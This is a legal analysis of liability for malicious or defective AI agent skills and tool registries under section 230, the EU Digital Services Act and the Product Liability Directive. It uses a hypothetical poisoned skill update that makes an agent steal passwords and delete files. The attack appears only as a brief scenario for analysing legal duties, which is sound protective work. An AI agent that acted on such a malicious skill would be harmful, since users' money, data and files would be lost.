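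Recent rulings differ on whether section 230 bars claims over a platform's own assurances. Users of OnlyFans sued over its contractual promise to provide the service with "reasonable care and skill", alleging that it ignored login data that would have exposed paid impostors. Tushnet (2026), in *contract, 230, and lack of specificity defeat "chat scam" claims against OnlyFans*, reports that section 230 did not bar this contract claim, although the suit had other problems. But in September 2026, in a ruling that is hard to reconcile with *Diep*, a California judge dismissed a suit alleging that Google had falsely advertised its Play Store as safe despite crypto-scam apps. According to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*, the judge found that section 230 barred the claims but let the plaintiffs amend them.

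A claimant has the best chance when a registry has made a specific, checkable statement. Vercel, for example, says it drops any skill that fails every audit. If a registry said this and then left such a skill in place, a firm that had relied on the statement could sue for misrepresentation. A general phrase such as "strong safety signals", which ClawHub pairs with "not a guarantee", is a much weaker basis for a claim. A registry that says nothing about safety runs the least risk, even though users need that information.

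### Removing and flagging tools

A registry also needs protection from authors who object when it removes or flags their tools. Section 230(c)(2) protects a service that acts in good faith to restrict material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". A second part protects companies that give others the technical means to block such material, including many filters and security scanners. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit applied that part to protect an antivirus company that had blocked another company's adware.

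*Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019) limited Section 230's protection for companies that block software. The two companies sold competing security software, and Malwarebytes changed its program to flag Enigma's products as "potentially unwanted" and block them, which Enigma called an attack on a rival. The Ninth Circuit held that the statute's phrase "otherwise objectionable" does not cover blocking software to harm a competitor. In 2023 the same court held that calling Enigma's products "malicious" and a "threat" could be a false statement of fact, and allowed a false advertising claim to go ahead.

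*Enigma* poses little risk to an independent registry that removes password stealers. An agent vendor that runs its own directory should be more careful, because it may compete with the developers it screens. If it labelled a rival's connector "malicious" without good evidence, it could face a claim that it would have avoided by not listing the connector. Declining to list a tool is an ordinary publishing decision, which section 230(c)(1) usually protects without a good-faith test.

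### No duty to act on a report

Section 230 does not require a service to do anything when someone reports harmful content. The Fourth Circuit decided this early on, in *Zeran v. AOL* (1997). An anonymous user had posted advertisements for offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number as the contact. Zeran received threats and complained to AOL repeatedly. The court held that AOL was not liable even after it knew about the posts. It reasoned that if notice created liability, services would tend to delete anything that anyone complained about.

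Courts have also applied the rule in cases involving much more serious harm. In *Doe v. Twitter* (2025), two people who had been abused as children sued over a video of the abuse that remained on the site. NCOSE (2026), the campaign group whose lawyers represent them, describes the ruling as protecting Twitter from liability for knowingly possessing and distributing the material. On 18 May 2026, the Supreme Court refused to review the ruling, according to Mealey's *High Court Won’t Review Ruling Finding X Immune Under CDA* (2026). The Ninth Circuit did let two narrower claims continue, one concerning a separate legal duty to report such material to a national clearinghouse and the other alleging that Twitter had made its reporting system too hard to use.

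Suppose a researcher tells a registry on Monday that a skill steals passwords, and the registry leaves it up until Friday. If a firm installs the skill on Wednesday, section 230 probably bars the firm from suing the registry over the delay. The firm might have a better case if a broken reporting form had kept the researcher from warning the registry. In the European Union, by contrast, a host that learns of illegal content must act quickly or risk losing its protection from liability.

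Registries often act on reports of malicious tools even when Section 230 gives them no reason to hurry. Vercel and Microsoft, for example, removed malicious skills within hours of Zenity reporting them. Companies with customers and reputations to protect have other reasons to respond, but those reasons are weaker for a small, free registry.

### Changes in the courts and in Congress

Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that courts, rather than Congress, have steadily weakened the statute. Its example is *California v. Meta*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on 10 August 2026. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the court held that section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give a company immunity from being sued. A company that loses on section 230 early in a case therefore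 usually has to litigate the rest of it before it can appeal.

Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) says in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that the ruling will expose services of every size to long and expensive lawsuits. EPIC welcomes it as a blow to the tech giants in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). Both have a point, but Meta can afford a trial, while a volunteer-run registry could win its case and still be ruined by the legal fees. Judges can still dismiss a claim at the start when the complaint itself shows that section 230 applies, and they can sometimes permit an early appeal, as in the casino case.

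Bills in Congress go much further. In December 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that would repeal section 230 two years after the bill's enactment. The Algorithm Accountability Act, from Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly, would require social media companies to take reasonable care that their recommendation algorithms do not cause physical injury. It would not help a firm that lost money to a skill. Any bill from this Congress that has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, as did a 2023 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have removed section 230 protection from claims involving generative AI.

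Supporters of repeal argue that a company will not spend enough on safety while other people bear the losses. This fairly describes the incentive for registries. A registry can often scan a skill or pause an update with far less effort than thousands of users would need to check it themselves. Opponents reply that services would face what EPIC, a critic of the companies, calls the "moderator's dilemma": remove everything that might be harmful, stop moderating altogether, or stop hosting other people's content. Faced with those options, a volunteer registry might well choose to close.

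If Congress repealed section 230, the firm would still have to prove that the registry was negligent, and in many states it would still face the rules against recovering purely financial losses. Repeal could also revive the approach of *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), in which a New York court treated an online service as a publisher because it moderated its message boards. An earlier decision had been more lenient to CompuServe, which did not review what it carried. Congress passed section 230 partly to reverse *Stratton Oakmont*. If courts returned to that approach, a registry that scanned its skills could face more liability than one that did not, unless Congress replaced section 230 with a rule that gave credit for reasonable screening.

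## The Digital Services Act and tool registries

A registry that ignores a clear warning about a malicious skill would probably keep its liability protection under section 230 in the United States but lose its protection in the European Union. The EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, has applied in full since February 2024. Keller and Barata's *Digital Services Act (DSA)* says the law creates both immunities and obligations, many of which depend on the category of service. The law also applies to companies outside the EU that have many users there or aim their services at EU countries.

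### Protection that ends with knowledge

A hosting service stores information at a user's request. Under Article 6 of the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), a host is not liable for that information as long as it has no actual knowledge that the information is illegal. To defeat a claim for damages, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it has that knowledge or awareness, it keeps its protection only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the content or block access.

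The act doesn't define "expeditiously" in hours. EU rules on terrorist content require hosts to remove it within one hour of an official order, but no similar deadline exists for malware. After Zenity reported malicious skills, Vercel and Microsoft removed them within 12 hours, which would probably have met the standard.

A report gives a host knowledge of illegal content only if a diligent host could identify the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination. A message that links to a skill's script and points out the line that sends passwords to a stranger's server would probably meet this test, but one that says only that the skill "looks dodgy" would not. A host also doesn't gain this knowledge just by being aware that some listed skills must be malicious, running a search function, or recommending skills to users.

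The content must also be illegal, which the DSA defines as contrary to EU law or the law of a member state. A password stealer clearly qualifies, because EU countries must criminalise the intentional distribution of programs designed mainly for hacking. A skill with an unintentional security flaw usually doesn't, unless it breaks a rule on product safety or security. The official MCP Registry's policy of leaving flawed servers listed is therefore less risky than it looks.

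As with section 230, a registry that loses the safe harbour is liable only if it broke some other rule, usually one in national law.

Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor stored information or look for signs of illegal activity. Courts can still order a host to remove a particular skill, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has allowed orders that extend to identical copies. OpenAI's clause disclaiming any duty to monitor apps matches the position it already has as a host under EU law.

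### Hosts, platforms and marketplaces

An online platform is a host that also makes the stored information available to the public at the author's request. The DSA has further rules for platforms, here called marketplaces, on which consumers can make contracts at a distance with traders (people or firms acting in the course of business).

| Service | Likely position under the DSA |
|---|---|
| ClawHub, which stores skills and offers them to the public | Host and online platform |
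| The official MCP Registry, which stores descriptions and pointers to code | Host and online platform for the descriptions only |
| GitHub's public repositories | Host and online platform |
| GitHub's private repositories | Host |
| An agent vendor's directory of submitted tools | Host and online platform, and a marketplace if consumers can buy from traders there |
| An agent while it runs a tool | Neither, because it is acting and not storing |

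The package store that holds an MCP server's code is a separate host with its own duties. A report to the MCP Registry can still matter, because information can be illegal due to the activity it relates to, and a listing that leads people to a password stealer plausibly qualifies. The registry would then have to remove the listing, although it could do nothing about the code.

Vercel's skills.sh is harder to classify, because it can list a skill without the author asking. Article 6 protects a host only for content it stores at a user's request, so Vercel might struggle to show that it hosts those listings. The site also doesn't fit the DSA's definition of a search engine, which must in principle cover all websites, or all those in a particular language. A court could interpret the hosting rule broadly enough to cover skills.sh, but Vercel's position is less certain than ClawHub's.

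A volunteer registry could fall outside the DSA, since the act covers services "normally provided for remuneration". It would then have none of the act's duties, but it would also lose the protection of Article 6. Non-profit status alone is unlikely to exempt a registry, because the European Commission treats Wikipedia, which is run by a non-profit, as one of the very large services it supervises under the act.

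Most registries of free skills are not marketplaces. ClawHub bans paid skills, and a hobbyist is not a trader. A company that gives away a skill to attract customers is a trader, but it is unclear whether a free download under an open-source licence counts as a consumer contract. A vendor's directory that let consumers subscribe to paid apps would look much more like an ordinary app store.

### What small operators escape

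The DSA exempts small enterprises from many of its rules for platforms. The EU defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and either annual turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €10 million. If a larger company controls a registry, the registry normally has to count the parent's staff, turnover and balance sheet too.

A small registry does not have to run an internal complaints system, take part in out-of-court dispute settlement, publish its user numbers or explain how it ranks tools. It also does not have to prioritise reports from "trusted flaggers", independent expert bodies that national regulators approve. A security organisation could apply for that status, but a registry with 20 staff would not have to prioritise its reports.

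One of these exemptions looks unwise for agent tools. Larger platforms must warn and then suspend users who frequently supply manifestly illegal content, but small platforms are exempt from this duty. An attacker who keeps uploading password stealers to a small registry may therefore keep the account even if the registry removes each skill.

Small hosts still have to follow the rules on terms, reports and removals, so a registry with three staff needs a working reporting form, just as GitHub does.

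### Terms, reports and removals

Article 14 requires a service to explain in plain language what it restricts and how it moderates, including any use of algorithms. The service must also be diligent, objective and proportionate when it enforces those restrictions. ClawHub would therefore have trouble defending a decision to ban one publisher of malware and ignore another where users in the EU are concerned, even though its rules say only that it "may" act.

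Under Article 16, every host must provide an easy way to report illegal content electronically. The form should let people explain the problem, give the exact location, leave a name and email address, and confirm that they are reporting in good faith. The host must acknowledge the report, make a timely and diligent decision, and tell the sender the result. The MCP Registry asks people to open an issue on GitHub, which could meet many of these requirements if someone reliably answers.

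A host must also tell the police promptly if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The theft of $60,000 from a bank account would not normally qualify.

Under Article 17, a host that removes or demotes a tool because it is illegal or breaks the host's terms must give the tool's author a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, whether software helped make it, and how the author can challenge it. OpenAI's terms allow it to remove an app for any reason, but in the EU it would often have to state the reason.

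A registry may therefore have to explain its decision to an author suspected of theft. The explanation need only be as precise as is reasonably possible in the circumstances, so the registry should be able to withhold details of how a scanner works. If the registry has no electronic contact details for the author, it does not have to provide a statement.

### Knowing who sells a tool

Before a trader can offer anything to EU consumers on a marketplace, Article 30 requires the marketplace to collect the trader's name, address, phone number, email address, identity document and payment details, plus any trade registration number. The trader must also promise to offer only lawful products. The marketplace must make its best efforts to check all this, show buyers the trader's contact details and suspend traders who don't correct errors.

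These rules address the example author's anonymity, but only where consumers can buy from traders. They wouldn't apply to a hobbyist's free skill. Even if they did, a thief might submit someone else's documents, and correctly identifying the author would not increase the author's $5,000.

Article 31 requires a marketplace to design its site so that traders can give the information the law demands. The marketplace must also make reasonable efforts to randomly check the products offered against official databases of illegal products. These databases may be of little use against a skill that became malicious only recently.

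Article 32 could do more good. A marketplace that learns a trader has sold an illegal product must tell consumers who bought it in the previous six months, identify the trader and explain how to seek redress. If it lacks the buyers' contact details, it must publish the information on its site. A registry of free skills has no such duty under the DSA, so it can delete a malicious skill without telling existing users. Those users most need a warning because their copies keep working.

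Under Article 6(3), a marketplace also loses its safe harbour from liability under consumer protection law if it presents a product in a way that would lead an average consumer to believe that the marketplace, or someone under its control, supplied it. Hiding the trader's identity until after the sale, or selling the product under the marketplace's own name, could create that belief. The EU's new Product Liability Directive uses the same test for defective products.

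If a consumer asks an agent for help with a tax return, and the agent adds a paid tool from the agent vendor's directory without naming the tool's author, the consumer may well think the vendor made it. The consumer could then try to use Article 6(3) against the vendor. Showing the author's name before the purchase would weaken that argument considerably. A ten-person firm could not use Article 6(3), because it is not a consumer.

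### Services with more than 45 million users

The heaviest duties apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large. These platforms and search engines must assess their systemic risks every year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to consumer protection, and take reasonable measures against them. The assessment must consider deliberate manipulation, which at a tool registry could include fake installs that push a malicious skill up the rankings.

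The European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, updated on 6 November 2026, includes Apple's App Store, with 123 million monthly users, and Google Play, with 284.6 million, but no code host or registry of agent tools. GitHub reported 10 to 11 million monthly users in early 2023, about a quarter of the threshold for designation. GitLab.com, another code host, had about 2.14 million users in December 2025, up from 1.73 million in June, according to Gorman's *Update file dmca.md*, a change to GitLab's legal pages.

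Registries that mainly serve agents may also stay below the threshold because the DSA counts people and organisations that use a platform or see what it publishes, and nobody sees the page when an agent fetches a skill. A person who told the agent to search might still count as a user, but the act has no clear rule for this.

The European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties this brings (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, 31 August 2026). ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to receive this designation, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

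The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that these users are only part of ChatGPT's user base. They argue that the chat function may be a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. The same argument could extend to the apps ChatGPT connects to, particularly if it uses them to answer searches. If the Commission rejects that argument, only the ordinary duties of a platform will apply to the app directory.

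The Commission had fined three platforms by early November 2026: X (€120 million), Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million). Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* identifies systemic risk and transparency as the Commission's two priorities. The X case partly concerned the site's blue tick, which X sold as a sign of a "verified" account without properly checking who was behind it. A tool directory that gave out "Verified" badges after equally thin checks could face a similar complaint, unless it was small enough to be exempt from the rule on deceptive design.

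National regulators supervise most smaller services and can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Users can complain to these regulators, and Article 54 lets them seek compensation for losses that a service causes by breaking its DSA duties. A fine based on turnover does not deter a volunteer registry that has none, and the prospect of paying compensation may not deter it either.

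### Personal data and the Russmedia judgment

For some personal data, a platform may have to act before anyone reports a problem. SCL's *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads* (2025) describes an advertisement posted in August 2018 on publi24.ro, a Romanian site run by Russmedia. The advertisement claimed that a woman offered sexual services and included her photos and phone number without her permission. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

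On 2 December 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU held that an online marketplace is responsible for the personal data in its users' advertisements, although prompt removal would have been a strong defence under Article 6 alone. According to the Court's *Data protection* (2025), the operator must identify advertisements with sensitive data before it publishes them, then verify that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent.

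The safe harbour does not protect platforms from claims under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. WSGR Data Advisor's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) calls this a departure from long-standing case law. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) was applying the directive that preceded the DSA, but Taylor Wessing (2025) concludes that platforms cannot use the DSA's exemptions to avoid the GDPR either. The DSA's text supports that conclusion because it leaves data protection law unaffected.

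Woods's *Image rights and false claims* (2025) reports disagreement about how far the judgment applies to other services. Taylor Wessing links the operator's responsibility to its use of the data for its own commercial purposes. A volunteer registry could therefore argue that the ruling does not cover it, while a company that uses its registry to attract paying customers would have a weaker argument. Bird & Bird's *CJEU's Russmedia decision* (2025) questions whether small firms and sites with many advertisements could carry out the checks.

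For tool registries, the ruling matters most when the tool itself contains personal data. Suppose a clinic's developer publishes a skill for sorting medical letters and leaves real patients' letters in the skill's folder as examples. A commercial registry that published the folder could face a GDPR claim from a patient even if it deleted the skill as soon as the patient complained.

The ruling helps the firm's client much less, because the client's records leaked from a laptop. The registry published the skill that copied those records but never held them. The client would have a better argument against a code host if the thief had posted the records in a public repository and they included, for example, health data.

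### Section 230 and the DSA compared

| | Section 230 | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the protection | The claim treats the service as the publisher of someone else's information | The service stores a user's information and does not know that it is illegal |
| Effect of a report | None | A precise report creates knowledge, and the host must then act quickly |
| Effect of voluntary screening | The service keeps its protection whatever it finds | The host keeps its protection, but what it finds can create knowledge |
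| The service's own statements | No protection | No protection |
| Marketplace duties | None in the statute | Identify traders and warn buyers about illegal products, unless the marketplace is small |
| Enforcement | Courts apply it as a defence to lawsuits | Regulators can impose fines, and users can claim compensation |

Suppose the ten-person firm is in the EU and got its skill from a registry that stores the files. The malicious update arrives on Sunday, and the thief empties the account that night. A user first reports the skill on Monday. The registry did not know on Sunday that the update was malicious, so Article 6 protects it from liability for the $60,000. Section 230 would probably protect it too.

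The results differ if the registry receives a precise report on Monday and does nothing, and the firm's copy updates on Wednesday. Section 230 would still probably bar the firm's claim. Under the DSA, the registry would struggle to show that it acted expeditiously, having done nothing for two days. The firm could then sue under national law, and the outcome would depend heavily on the country. French negligence law has no general bar on claims for purely financial loss, while the main German negligence rule does not cover such losses.

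The firm could also argue under Article 54 that the registry broke its duty to handle the report in time. The firm would have to prove that a timely decision would have prevented the theft. This looks like a good claim, though there is little case law on it. The client and the employee have weaker claims because Article 54 gives rights only to people who use the service.

Now suppose the registry removes the skill on Monday afternoon. The firm's copy had already updated on Sunday, and the thief waits until Thursday to use the stolen password. The registry has done what Article 6 requires. It has no duty under the DSA to tell the firm, even though a warning on Monday would have given the firm three days to change the password.

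When a registry only links to GitHub, the firm receives the update from GitHub, and reporting a malicious skill to the registry does not give GitHub knowledge of it. Someone who finds such a skill should therefore report it to both.

### Does the DSA reward not looking?

If knowledge ends the protection, a registry operator might think it safer not to scan anything. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* explains that in older case law, the Court of Justice made the safe harbour depend on whether a service played a "neutral" or an "active" role. An operator that inspected every skill could therefore also have feared that a court would call its role active.

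Article 7 largely removes that fear. A host does not lose its protection solely because it looks for illegal content voluntarily, in good faith and with diligence. In a 2021 case about YouTube, the Court had already held that automated measures to detect copyright infringement did not make the site's role active. Van de Kerkhof goes further in *To Host or Not to Host*, finding that hosts with sophisticated moderation enjoy a "seemingly widening exemption".

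But Article 7 does not let a host ignore what it finds. The DSA's recitals, which explain its provisions, confirm that a host can gain knowledge through its own investigations. This is reasonable when a scan clearly identifies a password stealer, because the registry can remove it, but uncertain results are more of a problem.

Suppose a registry scans 100,000 skills and the scanner flags 1,000, of which 50 are malicious. At 15 minutes each, checking the flagged skills would take one person 250 hours, or more than six weeks. If someone used one of the 50 to steal from a firm in the fifth week, the firm's lawyer would argue that the registry had been aware of the warning signs for a month. The registry could block all 1,000 at once, but it would then remove 950 harmless tools and have to explain the removals to their authors. Under the DSA, hosts that use automated tools are also expected to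 keep errors as low as possible.

A registry that never ran the scan would avoid all this work and keep its safe harbour, while the 50 malicious skills stayed available. The objection is therefore partly right. Article 7 protects a registry that scans and then acts on what it finds, but a registry with too few staff to follow up its scans still has a legal reason not to run them. Temporarily pausing new installs of the most suspicious skills would reduce the risk with modest inconvenience to honest authors.

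Section 230 avoids this problem, but only by letting a registry leave a password stealer up after finding it. The DSA requires only very large platforms and search engines to look for such risks, and no registry of agent tools is among them.

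## Product liability that contracts cannot exclude

When a host loses its protection under the Digital Services Act, the victim still has to find another rule that the host broke. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, will provide one for certain kinds of harm from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage that their defective products cause. It replaces a 1985 directive and settles a long argument over whether software counts as a product by explicitly including it.

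The new rules apply to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The first published version set the cut-off a day later, so a product launched on 9 December would have fallen under neither the old directive nor the new one. A correction in May 2026 fixed the error.

Tools already in circulation stay under the old rules until someone modifies them substantially. An update usually counts as a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard and changes the product's purpose or performance in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment. An update that makes an invoice skill steal passwords would qualify.

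### What happens to the disclaimers

Under Article 15 of the directive, neither a contract nor national law may limit or exclude liability to the injured person. OpenAI's $100 cap and the MIT licence's exclusion of all liability would therefore fail against a claim under the directive, even if the victim had ticked a box to accept them. The court would not need to decide whether the clause was fair, although it would under the EU's rules on consumer contracts.

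Warnings protect manufacturers little better than contractual exclusions do. According to the recitals of the European Union's directive, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. OpenAI's advice in capital letters to enable only trusted apps might slightly lower the level of safety people expect, but it would not decide the case.

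Businesses can still agree among themselves who bears the final cost. If a vendor had to pay a consumer €2,000 because of a listed tool, the indemnity in its directory terms could let it recover the money from the tool's author. Under Article 12(2), a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can waive its right to recover from that firm, and the waiver is binding.

That waiver applies only if someone offers it, however, and the listing terms of OpenAI and Anthropic instead require an indemnity. A two-person company with a useful connector would have little power to negotiate an exception.

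### Is a page of instructions software?

Software is a product under the directive whether it runs on the user's device, runs in the cloud or is supplied as a subscription service. Agents and remote MCP servers are therefore products. Recital 13 excludes information, which includes the content of e-books and "the mere source code of software".

Many skills contain only instructions in English. Their authors could compare them to a handbook and cite *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), a useful precedent decided under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a skin reaction. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

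The directive's treatment of digital manufacturing files also helps the author, because it suggests that not every file of instructions for a machine counts as software. These files, such as designs for 3D printers, are products because they control machines that make physical objects. Lawmakers would hardly have needed to add them if all such instructions were already software.

The claimant would answer that an agent acts on a skill, while a newspaper only informs its reader. Recital 13 describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". The horseradish reader could have questioned the five hours, but an agent may delete a folder before anyone has seen the instruction. The phrase "mere source code" is also a weak defence. Python scripts are normally distributed as source code, so excluding all source code would exempt much ordinary software from the law. The phrase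 makes more sense if it means code that people publish for others to read or build on.

The claimant seems to have the better argument when a skill directs an agent's actions, and a weaker one when it only supplies background knowledge. No court has yet ruled on the question.

Whether a skill is itself a product matters mostly for skills that users find for themselves. Under the directive, a component is any item, "tangible or intangible", that forms part of a product or connects to it, and it need not be a product itself. If a vendor builds a page of bad instructions into its agent and they make the agent dangerous, the vendor is liable for a defective agent.

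### Companies and hobbyists

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else make it, or sells it under their own name. The product must reach the market through a commercial activity, but it can be free. Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A supply is commercial if the supplier charges a price or uses personal data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Posting code in an open repository doesn't make a supply commercial by itself.

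The author in the example, an individual who gives away an MIT-licensed skill, almost certainly falls outside the directive. Leaving out the licence would not change this. The skill would no longer be open source, but someone who shares it as a hobby still isn't supplying it commercially.

It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a company gives away a skill to attract customers. Writing as an Austrian developer about to release an app, Januschewsky (2026) doubts in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a free download on a company's website would qualify, but is not certain. The recitals support this view because they treat products given away in a sponsoring campaign as commercial.

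A consultancy that substantially rewrites a hobbyist's skill and sells the result becomes the manufacturer of the new version. It has the same defences as other manufacturers and also escapes liability if it proves that the defect lay in a part it did not change.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. These roles suit physical goods better than skills, because when a developer in Texas posts a skill online, there may be nobody in the EU in either role.

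### Does listing a tool bring it under the vendor's control?

An agent vendor is liable for a defective tool if the tool became a component of the agent within the vendor's control. Under Article 4(5), the vendor has control if it connects the tool itself or "authorises or consents to" someone else connecting it.

According to the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid others. It does consent if it presents another company's component as part of its own product. In one example, a manufacturer presents a smart television as including a video app, which the buyer has to download from a third party's website. The television's manufacturer is liable for defects in the app, alongside the app's manufacturer.

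A vendor's directory of tools falls somewhere between these examples.

| How the tool reaches the agent | Is it within the vendor's control? |
|---|---|
| The user installs it from an outside registry | Probably not |
| The vendor's help pages recommend the registry | Probably not |
| The vendor reviews it and lists it in its own directory | Arguable, and more likely if users add it inside the product |
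| The vendor advertises it as a feature of the agent | Yes |
| The agent finds and installs it | Unsettled |

Approving a tool for a directory looks much like authorising it in the ordinary sense. Anthropic, for example, undertakes to review software before and after listing it. A vendor would reply that a directory only recommends tools, and that few people think a phone's manufacturer made every app in its store. OpenAI could also point to its terms, in which it denies having developed or verified third-party apps, although a contract cannot change what the vendor actually did.

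When an agent installs a skill on its own initiative, the vendor's software makes the connection. A claimant could argue that the vendor has therefore integrated the skill itself, and the vendor would answer that the user gave the order.

This test could discourage vendors from reviewing tools. A vendor that approves every tool is more likely to be liable for them than one that lets users install anything from anywhere. That liability could extend to free skills whose hobbyist authors are exempt. Even if a vendor doesn't review tools, its agent must still be safe.

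### What makes an agent defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety the law requires or the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, including some careless ones, and how other products are likely to affect it once connected. They also consider cybersecurity requirements such as those in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

This probably gives the victim of a poisoned skill the best claim against the vendor. Vendors know that people will install strangers' skills, because they built the feature that allows it. A victim could argue that an agent is unsafe if it lets a newly updated skill delete files without asking the user, whoever wrote the skill. The vendor might respond that the user had switched off the confirmation prompts. It could also point out that releasing a safer version later does not in itself show that the earlier one was defective.

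### Updates and intruders

A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product's release. Article 11(2) removes that defence if the defect came from an update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Control continues for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A company that released a defect-free skill in January and made it defective with an update in June is therefore liable for the harm the June version causes.

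Under Article 13, a third party's role in causing the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. If a hacker exploits a weakness that made the product defective, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. However, a court can reduce the award if the victim was careless, for instance by ignoring a security update.

Liability is harder to assign when a thief takes over a company's publishing account and sends out a malicious update. The company would argue that it never wrote or approved the update. The recitals offer some support, because they excuse a manufacturer when someone else causes the product to leave the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will. The victim would argue that the update system was defective because one stolen password could open it. That argument is persuasive if the company had not turned on two-factor login.

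### Proving what went wrong

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard when the product is an AI agent. To ease this burden, the directive lets the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once a claim looks plausible, and the court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to do so. The court also presumes a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned.

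Article 10(4) applies when technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively hard to prove even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or effect is likely for the court to presume it. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can challenge any of these presumptions.

An employee whose photos disappeared overnight could ask for the vendor's logs of which skill ran which command. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), companies may have to compile and organise such evidence, not just hand over existing files. Good logs would help a vendor attribute the loss to the skill, provided the agent itself had adequate safeguards.

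### Which losses count

Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for three types of damage: death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless its owner used it exclusively for work; and the destruction or corruption of data that nobody used for work. They can also recover financial losses that result from such damage.

| Loss in the example | Does the directive cover it? |
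|---|---|
| The firm's stolen $60,000 | No, because the firm is a company and the loss is purely financial |
| The client's $25,000 after the leak | No, because leaking data is not destroying it and the loss is purely financial |
| The firm's own business records, if the skill had deleted them | No, because they are professional data |
| The employee's private photos | Yes, if someone is liable for the defect |

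The directive therefore covers none of the $85,000. It would not cover a consumer's lost savings either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the directive excludes lost money, and reports a 13 October warning from the bank JPMorgan Chase that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses themselves.

The employee's claim may be small. If a recovery service restored the photos for $400, the employee could claim $400, but if a free backup existed, there might be no loss to claim. Compensation for distress over the lost photos depends on national law. The employee could not claim for a photo also used on the firm's website, because data with any professional use is not covered. The rule for property is more generous, so an employee who owned the laptop and used it both at home and at work could claim if the skill ruined it.

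The employee must also find someone to sue. The skill's author is exempt as a hobbyist, and the agent's vendor probably did not consent to a skill from a public registry, so the claim would depend on showing that the agent itself was defective.

The directive does not affect other claims. The firm can still sue in contract or negligence, and people whose personal data leaked can still bring claims under data protection law.

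### One month to name a supplier

Under Article 8(3), a victim who cannot identify a responsible company in the EU can ask a distributor for help. A distributor is a business that passes on a product without making or importing it. If it does not name a responsible company, or the distributor that supplied the product to it, within a month, it becomes liable.

Article 8(4) extends this to online marketplaces, but only if they lose their safe harbour under Article 6(3) of the DSA because of how they present a product. Suppose a vendor's directory sold a tax tool that appeared to be the vendor's own, and the tool wiped a customer's private files. If the customer asked on 1 March who made it, the vendor would have until 1 April to answer. Neither a username nor the address of a Texas developer with no representative in Europe would be enough.

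Most registries of free skills will escape this rule because consumers don't buy anything there and hobbyists' skills are outside the directive. A commercial registry that distributes other companies' free skills is more exposed, since the directive applies regardless of price. It would argue that it is only an intermediary. Distributors may face stricter rules in Denmark. According to Reed Smith, the Danish government proposes to keep a national rule on distributors' liability. Under that rule, if the victim proves the defect and the damage, the distributor must show that it did not make the product dangerous.

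A distributor that names a supplier in time avoids liability even if the supplier is bankrupt. The directive allows, but does not require, member states to set up compensation schemes for victims who cannot find a solvent defendant.

### National laws in early December 2026

Each member state has to pass its own law by 9 December. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress. Germany's parliament then passed its law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. As of 4 December, Austria had only a ministry's draft.

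In countries that miss the deadline, victims generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Courts there must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and victims may be able to claim compensation from the state. In January, an Austrian and a German with the same complaint about the same agent could therefore have different cases.

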